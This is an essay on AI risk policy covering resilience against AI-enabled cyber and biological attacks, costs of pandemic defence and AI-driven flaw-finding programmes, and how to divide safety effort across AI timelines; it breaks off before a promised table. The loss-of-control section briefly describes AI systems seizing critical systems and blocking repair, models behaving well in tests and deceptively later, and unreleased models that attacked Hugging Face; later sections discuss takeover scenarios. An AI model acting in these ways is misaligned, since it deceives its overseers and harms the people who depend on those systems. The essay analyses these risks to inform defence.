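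Cyberattacks are the best case, because damaged computers can usually be repaired and defenders have a long record of adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how software companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, improving operating systems and releasing fixes faster. Tools that find flaws automatically had outperformed unaided humans for years, and defenders adopted them because they had better access to their own systems. While defenders were adjusting, teenagers could still bring down major websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. A capability may spread in months, while an underfunded hospital can take years to replace its equipment.

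Resilience measures can work against biological attacks at several points, because an attacker who has advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against existing bioterrorism will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism. They are probably right about the type of defence, but the amount needed is less certain, because a system that copes with one attempt a decade may not cope with twenty a year. Recovery is also more limited than after a cyberattack, because deaths, unlike economic damage, cannot be reversed.

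### When nobody is left to recover

Loss of control is the hardest case for resilience. Societies usually learn from a disaster and prepare better for the next one, but some losses of control would leave nobody able to do so. An AI that had taken over critical systems might also prevent people from repairing them. Toner limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience with criminals getting new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

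There may also be no time to adapt. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use internally. Release rules do not cover those models, and the adaptation buffer does not apply because the danger would arise before the model spread. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased.

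Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company would not trust a system with important decisions until it had performed well on smaller ones, so a system that dangerously misread its instructions would fail early. This is a reason to think the catastrophe unlikely, but it would not help anyone recover from it. The argument is also weaker if a system can behave well during tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but expect engineers to find ways of detecting it.

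Their other reply is that the same defences work against people and machines. An AI system would have to break into a power grid to seize it, and a well-protected grid is harder for any attacker to break into. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the routes to a complete loss of control involve attacks of this kind, and that better defences would stop half of them. Resilience would then cut the chance of extinction by 15%, even though it could do nothing once control was lost. This would change the earlier comparison with prevention, which assumed no effect on extinction. But nobody has good evidence for the 30%, and a system much better at hacking than any human might defeat defences designed for human attackers.

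Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower loss of control, in which institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer supervise it. Resilience could do more here. Governments could keep AI out of certain roles until it had proved trustworthy, as they do with new medicines, and require a person to approve decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. They could also remove harmful AI decision-makers from company boards or public offices, but only while officials still had the power to do so. Bernardi and colleagues also list making sure that AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them, but this defence requires changing the AI itself, so it depends on prevention succeeding.

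Some resilience measures could increase this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups and describe three as "no regret": strengthening institutions such as the free press, building expertise and transparency, and direct defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes releasing open models and making AI widely available to defenders. They think the measures in this group would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

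Only some of these measures can be reversed. A government can stop subsidising open models, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely may accept that risk in return for better defences now, while someone who thinks it likely and close will not. Whether to adopt these measures depends on a forecast of what AI will become, unlike the decision to install a backup generator or patch software faster.

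## Costing two resilience programmes, pandemic defence and software security

Pandemic defence and software security probably have the strongest claim to pay for themselves even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Viruses crossed from animals to people, and criminals broke into computers, long before anyone built an advanced AI model. Planners can use that history to check whether the everyday benefits alone exceed the cost.

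### What pandemic defences cost

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues asked the American government to support five kinds of defence, but they gave a price for only one, an early-warning system at $80 million a year. Another of the five was keeping factories ready to make vaccines. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimated the cost of a worldwide programme to do this.

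| Defence | How it works | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning sequencing | Laboratories read all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and patients, so they can notice a pathogen nobody was looking for | $80 million a year, for the US |
| Stockpiles | A national reserve holds respirators and medicines for the first days of an outbreak | No figure |
| Standby manufacturing | Factories keep equipment and staff ready to switch to a new vaccine | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year, for the world |
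| Air cleaning | Ultraviolet light or glycol vapour cleans the air inside buildings | No figure; large trials would come first |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order check who is buying and what they have ordered | No figure; companies would do the checking |

The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. If the early-warning system reduced the loss from a similar pandemic by 0.1%, it would save $13.8 billion. At $80 million a year, the system would break even if the probability of such a pandemic were about 0.6% a year, or one every 170 years.

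The 0.1% is a fairly modest assumption. Glennerster and colleagues quote an estimate that being able to make 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $14 billion a day. The system would therefore save the assumed 0.1% if its warning brought vaccines forward by a single day, but it would save nothing if officials ignored the warning.

### How often pandemics come

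Large pandemics are too rare to count directly, so Glennerster and colleagues followed an earlier method and estimated size and frequency separately. For size, they relied mainly on 271 epidemics since 1600 with known durations and death tolls. A curve fitted to these implies that about 2.7% of epidemics are at least as deadly as Covid. For frequency, they used only the latest 20 years of the data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. Multiplying 7/20 by 2.7% gives about 1% a year, or one pandemic at least as deadly as Covid every 105 years.

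At that rate, the early-warning system saves $138 million a year on average and costs $80 million. The margin is thin enough to question, but the true rate could be higher, because the 20 years were unusually quiet and climate change may bring more viruses from animals to people. Counting only the 1918 flu and Covid gives two such pandemics in little more than a century, or about 2% a year.

The rate could also be lower. The 1% estimate corresponds to a Covid death toll of about 7.5 million over three years, but the same study's table of past pandemics lists 21.3 million. At the higher toll, the fitted curve gives a probability of about 0.5% a year, which is below the break-even point.

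However, a deadlier pandemic also does more damage, and the $13.8 trillion leaves out deaths. Glennerster and colleagues value a life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and put the cost of lost schooling during Covid at $10 trillion. Adding the schooling and 7.5 million deaths raises the total loss to about $33.5 trillion and lowers the break-even probability to 0.24%. With 21.3 million deaths, the loss is about $51.5 trillion and the break-even probability is 0.16%. With either death toll, pandemics are three to four times as frequent as they need to be for the system to pay for itself.

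The assumed reduction matters more than the death toll.

| Assumed cut in the loss | Break-even probability, counting lost output only | Break-even probability, with schooling and 7.5 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 0.1% | 0.6% a year | 0.24% a year |
| 0.01% | 5.8% a year | 2.4% a year |

If the system cuts the loss by only 0.01%, a 1% chance of a pandemic does not justify it on either count. Building it would be justified only if AI, or some other new danger, added at least 1.4 percentage points a year to the chance of a pandemic. The system is therefore no-regret if it works moderately well, but if it works badly, the case for it depends on a forecast of AI risk. A trial could narrow down how well it works much sooner than anyone could settle the forecast.

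### Factories on standby

An early warning is more useful if factories can respond to it. It took about two years to supply enough Covid vaccine for 70% of the world's people, and Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that delay to expanding production after approval. They therefore costed a programme that builds general-purpose vaccine capacity before any pandemic, then pays an annual fee to reserve some of it. With some further building during the pandemic, this capacity could produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people within six months.

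They compared this programme with a demanding alternative, in which governments wait for the pandemic and then build as much capacity as they can, as fast as possible. Under both plans, governments build factories before clinical trials finish. That would normally be wasteful, because about 70% of vaccine programmes fail in trials, but during a pandemic the time saved can be worth the risk.

Glennerster and colleagues estimated that building in advance would leave the world more than $500 billion better off than waiting, after costs and in present value (future sums converted to today's money). Their estimate allows for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them. The initial $60 billion plus $5 billion a year for ever comes to about $185 billion in present value at their discount rate of 4%. By a rough calculation from these figures, the programme would still break even if pandemics came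 only about a quarter as often as Glennerster and colleagues assumed.

The benefits are large because expected losses are $712 billion a year. Deaths account for 73% of that, lost output 16% and lost schooling 11%. Glennerster and colleagues then changed their assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $712 billion |
| Pandemics half as frequent | $356 billion |
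| Pandemics twice as frequent | $1,165 billion |
| No cap on severity, short of extinction | $1,486 billion |
| Future losses discounted at 2% a year instead of 4% | $2,136 billion |

Glennerster and colleagues took their cap on severity from the highest credible death toll for the 1918 flu, 100 million people, to avoid extrapolating too far beyond their data. Those data begin in 1600, so they leave out the Black Death, which by some estimates killed 30% of Europe's population. A pandemic designed with help from AI might also exceed the cap, but the study's estimates come from past epidemics. The $500 billion gain therefore doesn't depend on any risk from AI, which makes standby manufacturing the best-supported no-regret measure of the five, even though it is far more expensive than early warning.

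### A defence that does depend on AI

DNA-synthesis screening helps only against people who order genetic material and misuse it, not against viruses that spread naturally from animals, so its value depends on how many such people there are and how often they succeed. Fist and colleagues expect AI to help these attackers more than defenders, though they do not say by how much. They reason that attackers are held back mostly by missing knowledge, while defenders are held back mostly by physical things such as factories.

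In the laboratory trial on novices, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42. As a rough guide, if successful attacks rose in the same proportion, screening would become 42% more valuable. At the ends of the trial's interval, it would become 26% less valuable or 162% more valuable. AI could also lead more people to attempt attacks, which the trial did not measure.

Screening might pass a no-regret test even without AI. Suppose it cost $100 million a year and would stop half of all attacks that could do as much economic damage as Covid (both figures are invented). It would pay for itself if such an attack came more than once in about 69,000 years. But that result depends almost entirely on the assumption that an attacker could cause a disaster on the scale of Covid. If the typical attack did $1 billion of damage, screening would pay for itself only if attacks came at least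 once every five years.

### How AI finds flaws in software

Companies have begun to use AI for software security on a large scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run by OpenAI in mid-October on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that an ordinary user's programs can reach. Other agents read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

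The next agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them. For the most promising flaws, agents then wrote exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of the machine. After grouping exploits that relied on the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control. The agents also wrote a patch, or repair, for each one. People reviewed the results, which was warranted because in an early run, 20 of 200 exploits that the agents reported as successful had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

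The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. If an expert also spends two days checking and repairing each flaw, at $1,000 a day, the total is about $3.1 million. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. At that rate, they would eventually exploit about 12 of the 948. The work would pay for itself if each of those 12 would otherwise have cost its victims about $250,000 in total, which seems likely for software as widely used as Linux. This benefit comes from preventing ordinary crime, so it doesn't depend on an AI catastrophe.

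Finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Two other approaches remove many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found. One is to rewrite old programs in a memory-safe language. Much old software is written in C, which lets a faulty program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers use such errors to take control of computers. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents most of these errors because its compiler rejects code that could cause them. Fist and colleagues recommend the Great Refactor, a project in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) into Rust before 2030. They expect it to save billions of dollars in security costs.

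The other approach is to put less code within an attacker's reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used its Claude models to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely. The OpenSSH server could run 4,500 lines of experimental code for users who had not logged in, before checking whether the owner had switched that feature on. The developers' fix put about 20% of the code out of those users' reach. Like a cap on losses, this protects a computer without anyone having to predict which flaw an attacker will use.

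### More flaws than repairs

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its most capable hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organisations took part at first, and according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Anthropic or outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious, and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

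The repairs were slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, found the low number of repairs odd. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he criticised the company for asking people to trust it instead of publishing details.

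The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, or 6%, by 22 May. By the end of November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Although the share patched had risen, the number waiting for a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

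Other counts look much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 repairs from 37,966 findings in early November. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a staggering failure. But maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet made most of the findings public. The ledger also seems to lag behind actual repairs. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that in September the ledger showed 202 repairs while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

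VulnCheck's stronger evidence concerns the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 of the 34 published reports about it. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude had called 91.5% serious and maintainers only 51.3%. Every exaggerated report takes up a maintainer's time, which counts of flaws don't include.

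Companies that repair their own code seem to do better. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that 33 organisations supplied the data and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. The true number is probably higher because, according to Todd, fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

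OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, shows a similar contrast. Its Codex Security tool checks a company's own code and proposes repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed since March. An automatic check put the number above 500,000. Through a project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI also pays security researchers to confirm flaws in open-source software, remove duplicates and test patches before a maintainer sees them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reported 1,995 findings on the project's dashboard on 25 October, with 679 patches written and 466 accepted. Accepted patches equalled 23% of findings, about twice Anthropic's share. Paying people to check findings may explain some of the difference, but the two projects cover different software and may not count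 findings in the same way.

A patch can also break something. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helps run Patch the Planet, studied more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 regressions, where the software worked worse than before. None weakened a security protection. The Great Refactor would need at least as much testing, because rewriting a whole program in Rust changes far more code than a patch does.

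Even an accepted patch protects nobody until users install it. Coverage of OpenAI's Linux run shows how easily people confuse the stages of patching. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing another outlet, reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws. According to Help Net Security, maintainers had accepted patches for 61 of the 948 flaws when the ten-day project ended, and patches for another 43 were in a testing version. The rest were at a much earlier stage, with patches that the agents had written.

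### The same tools in attackers' hands

An attacker could run the same search and keep the exploits. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos make flaws cheaper to find and exploit, and that the period when people find flaws quickly but repair them slowly is dangerous.

Partial repair gives limited protection against such an attacker. If maintainers fixed 90% of the 948 Linux flaws, someone who repeated the $1.2 million search would still find about 95, at roughly $12,800 each. If they fixed 99%, the search would find nine or ten, at about $128,000 each. A government could easily afford that, though many criminals could not. This is a strong argument for rewriting code or exposing less of it, because both can remove flaws that a search would miss.

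So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that defenders found. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. This count cannot include flaws that attackers discovered and kept secret. Attackers may also not yet have models as good as Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders.

Different people appear to be finding the same flaws. Between early September and early November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. One security firm found a flaw using OpenAI's model, and another, Wiz, independently found both flaws that the maintainers later fixed. If two friendly teams can find the same flaw, a hostile one probably can too. Keeping flaws secret is therefore a poor defence, and it makes sense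 to search for them first, as long as repairs follow.

The case for these programmes still relies on a forecast of when attackers will get comparable tools, because defenders need to finish first. Open models trail closed ones by only months. Limits on access can also slow defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that OpenAI's restrictions leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. In October, Anthropic opened its programme to more defenders, including small hospitals and volunteer maintainers, but kept its least restricted access for a few organisations that it vets with the US government.

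### Why good investments lack money

Pandemic defence would cost little compared with the losses from pandemics. The proposed early-warning system would cost each American about 24 cents a year. Standby vaccine capacity would cost $5 billion a year, about 0.7% of the $712 billion that the world can expect to lose to pandemics annually. Nobody has bought these measures yet, either because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer or because the stated price leaves out some of the cost.

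Pandemic defence is underfunded mainly because much of the benefit goes to others. Covid vaccines sold for between $6 and $40, while Glennerster and colleagues quote an estimate that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. A company that builds a factory in advance may wait decades for a pandemic, and will then face pressure to keep its prices low. Governments face a milder version of this problem, since a country that prepares leaves more vaccine for everyone else. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the US would gain $61 billion by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion.

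The case for the early-warning system is less clear for a single country. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output, so its share of the $13.8 trillion would be about $3.5 trillion. If only that loss is counted, a 0.1% reduction gives a break-even probability of about 2.3% a year, well above the estimated 1%. If a pandemic also killed a million Americans, and each life is valued at $7.2 million, as in one American estimate, the break-even probability falls to about 0.75%. A finance minister who counts only lost output at home could therefore reasonably reject a programme that is clearly worthwhile for the world.

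Attention also fades between disasters. In its summary of the vaccine study, the Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago warned of pandemic fatigue and of plans that might shut down valuable vaccine capacity left over from Covid.

The stated price of software security programmes leaves out much of the work. Research cited by OpenAI found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it examined, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many of those developers are volunteers. OpenAI has promised $1 billion over six months to help essential services and poorly funded organisations defend themselves, but Exame points out that recipients will get subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, not cash. In the Linux example, the experts' time cost $1.9 million and the computing $1.2 million. A funder who pays only for the computing leaves the maintainers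 to cover the larger cost, so the programme is not no-regret for them.

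## Dividing effort between short and long timelines

Repairing software and keeping vaccine factories ready are useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Much other work on AI risk is useful only if AI arrives at the right time. A detailed plan for making today's models safer could be vital if the danger comes next year, but will probably be out of date if it comes in 2045. Persuading school pupils to become safety researchers would not help in a crisis in 2027, because they will still be at school, but could matter a great deal in 2045.

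Funders and researchers therefore have to divide their effort among possible timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

### Dates for different things

Published timelines differ by decades, partly because they refer to different milestones. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date (the date by which he thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount, to 2030.

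That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Some of the 20-year gap comes from the difference in milestones rather than from disagreement, because a company could stop needing programmers long before AI outperformed 90% of lawyers.

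Timelines can also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. On 5 November, METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI progress at the company, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

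Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for a system good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%. His version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would speed up as much by November as METR's report implied.

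Others read the evidence differently. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal usage data that AI completes much shorter tasks at OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks imply. The length of the research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his evidence and METR's are largely about different companies. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary.

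| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best humans without AI | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, April | AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), 2030 (Lifland) |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher, March | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
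| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

### The case for preparing for many dates

Ord argued in March 2026 that people should adopt "broad" timelines, which spread the probability over many years, instead of choosing between short and long ones. His own 80% range ran from three years to a hundred. His first reason was that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who is sure of a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. His second was that individual forecasters are unsure, including those known for predicting early dates.

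Ord's main example was Kokotajlo, who at the time thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converted the forecast into American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who treated the most likely term as certain would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

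Ord warned officials against waiting for certainty and against picking whichever date in the credible range suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

He recommended a mixed portfolio instead. He thought governments, academics and civil society should give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he also thought people already working on AI risk undervalued projects that take five years or more.

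One reason to start long-term projects is that they can grow. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and he thinks their donations have done thousands of times as much good as his own would have. Founding a research field or training students can have a similar effect. Another reason is that the world may be very different by 2035, with different leading AI companies, a different political climate and a Chinese chip industry strengthened by the export controls meant to hold it back. Work tailored to the present administration would lose much of its value, while a larger pool of trained people could adapt.

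Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect, to show that a wide forecast of when transformative AI will arrive should discourage slow projects only a little. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book has about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to arrive in time. The book is therefore a better choice than a project with an immediate effect if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when it arrives in time. That threshold rises to two times for someone who puts the chance at 50%, and to five times for someone who puts it at 80%.

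A slow project can therefore be worth starting despite fairly large disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive, but only if it could do a lot of good. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For someone who accepts that forecast, a five-year project is worth starting only if it could do several times as much good as the alternatives.

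### The case for concentrating on early dates

A funder needs to consider both the probability of each scenario and its leverage, meaning the good that a given amount of effort can be expected to do if that scenario happens. Many people who work on AI risk think leverage is highest in short timelines, even if those timelines are not the most likely.

Some argue for focusing on short timelines because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem if advanced AI arrives soon, so each person contributes more. Those people also know more about the conditions they are preparing for, because the companies, techniques and governments involved will be much like today's. The danger is probably greater as well, so there is more risk to reduce. Finally, people who prepare for an early date can switch to longer projects if it passes without incident, but they can't do the two in the reverse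 order.

The argument about switching is strong for work that people can do equally well later, but much weaker for anything that has to grow. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a training programme doubles the number of safety researchers every five years. If it starts in 2026, there will be eight times as many by 2041, but only four times as many if a funder spends the first five years on emergency preparations instead.

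One researcher who replied to Ord gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. This researcher expected work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful, and to do little damage, if timelines turned out to be long. Another reader doubted that the damage would be small, arguing that AI companies have used the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, which brings it closer.

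*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it preserves is a good one, and that the quality of that future may depend on when advanced AI arrives. Both sides had mostly left this out. Two Forethought researchers compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

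| AI research fully automated by | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 future scores lower than the 2035 one mainly because sudden progress could let a handful of people seize power. The 2045 future scores lower because China or another authoritarian state is more likely to be in the lead by then. The two researchers' figures differ by a factor of about three to five, but the ratios between scenarios are closer. Work on the 2027 scenario has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more than work on the 2035 scenario to be equally valuable on one researcher's estimates, and by 54% more on the other's. They consider many of these numbers guesses, and say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

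Forethought thinks the best timelines to plan for depend partly on the kind of resource. Within a range of two to ten years, people who already know the field and can start immediately have the most leverage at the short end. Funders have more leverage nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years, with no time to train researchers or build organisations. People trying to improve the long-run future, rather than prevent a takeover, may do best by planning for dates more than ten years away, because an AI takeover, which would make their work worthless, is less likely in those scenarios.

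### Models of when to spend

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared reasons to act early with reasons to wait. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, because distant dangers are hard to foresee, or repeat what others would have done anyway. He thought it could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But he thought work that corrects the direction of a field, improves people's skills or recruits more people is worth more the earlier it happens, perhaps ten times more. He added that research whose steps must be done in sequence needs an early start, however many people join later.

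Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on strategy and growth and leave most of the specialised research for later. He assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median estimate from AI experts for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, a field that followed this plan would have had about three years for the specialised research.

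A reader of the article objected that a person working now would contribute a larger share of the total work if AI came in 10 years than if it came in 50. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this idea by comparing safety work for AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later").

His main assumption was about diminishing returns. If nobody knows whether a problem will take a million dollars or a billion to solve, going from $1 million to $10 million adds about as much to the chance of success as going from $10 million to $100 million. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total spent, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to that total. The ratio of the value of extra work on the soon problem to extra work on the later one is

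(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work that people will ever do on the problem before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians, 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though AI was thought to be almost five times less likely to come soon.

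This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. His second model assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done, so a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase decades later. The amount of future work then cancels out. The value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is the probability ratio, 0.22, multiplied by the ratio of the work already done on the later problem to that done on the soon one, which his colleagues put at 3. The product is 0.66, so extra work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. Training people is closer to the second model and solving a specific technical problem is closer to the first, so a field can reasonably train people for later dates while solving specific technical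 problems for earlier ones.

The results are sensitive to the estimates. His colleagues' figures for r_later / r_soon ranged from 1.4 to 30. Replacing the median with 1.4 in the first model gives a value ratio of 0.46, which makes work on the later problem about twice as valuable as work on the sooner one.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety should spend it to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most things, goes well. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. Influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling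 off.

They calculated that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year during the 2020s, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. If the median date for AGI was 2030, the best rate was about 25% if safety was easy and 35% if it was hard. But if the median was 2040, the best rate was about 18% if safety was easy and less than 10% if it was hard. Saving can make sense when success needs more preparation than the funder can currently afford, provided there is time to reach the steep part of the curve.

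The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. It handles research paid for by others poorly, and it assumes the funder's spending cannot delay AGI, which is the aim of some safety work. Its estimate of the money available was soon out of date because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month after the date of the figures. A funder who follows a schedule based on compound growth is also relying on a forecast of investment returns.

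If the funder learned that AGI was six months away and could still spend 10% of the remaining money, the model's outcome measure was 36% better than without a warning. This is a reason to plan for a late burst of spending, but such a plan depends on the funder recognising the warning. The reactions to METR's report show that experts can disagree about whether a warning has arrived.

### A worked example

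Suppose a funder considers three scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives in the short, medium or long term. An "early" forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and a "late" forecaster gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Both think effort has three times as much leverage in the short scenario as in the others. All these numbers are invented.

If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, spending a share x of the budget on a scenario with probability p and leverage L yields p × L × ln(x). An extra pound there yields an amount proportional to p × L / x. In the best split, an extra pound yields the same amount in every scenario, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving money between them. Each scenario's share is therefore its p × L divided by the sum of p × L across all three scenarios.

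The early forecaster's products are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.6, so the shares are 56%, 25% and 19%. The late forecaster's products are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2, so the shares are 25%, 42% and 33%.

The table shows how much worse each split does than the best one, on the model's scale. The percentages in brackets, which are easier to interpret, give the share of the budget that a funder using the best split could lose and still do as well as one using the listed split with the full budget.

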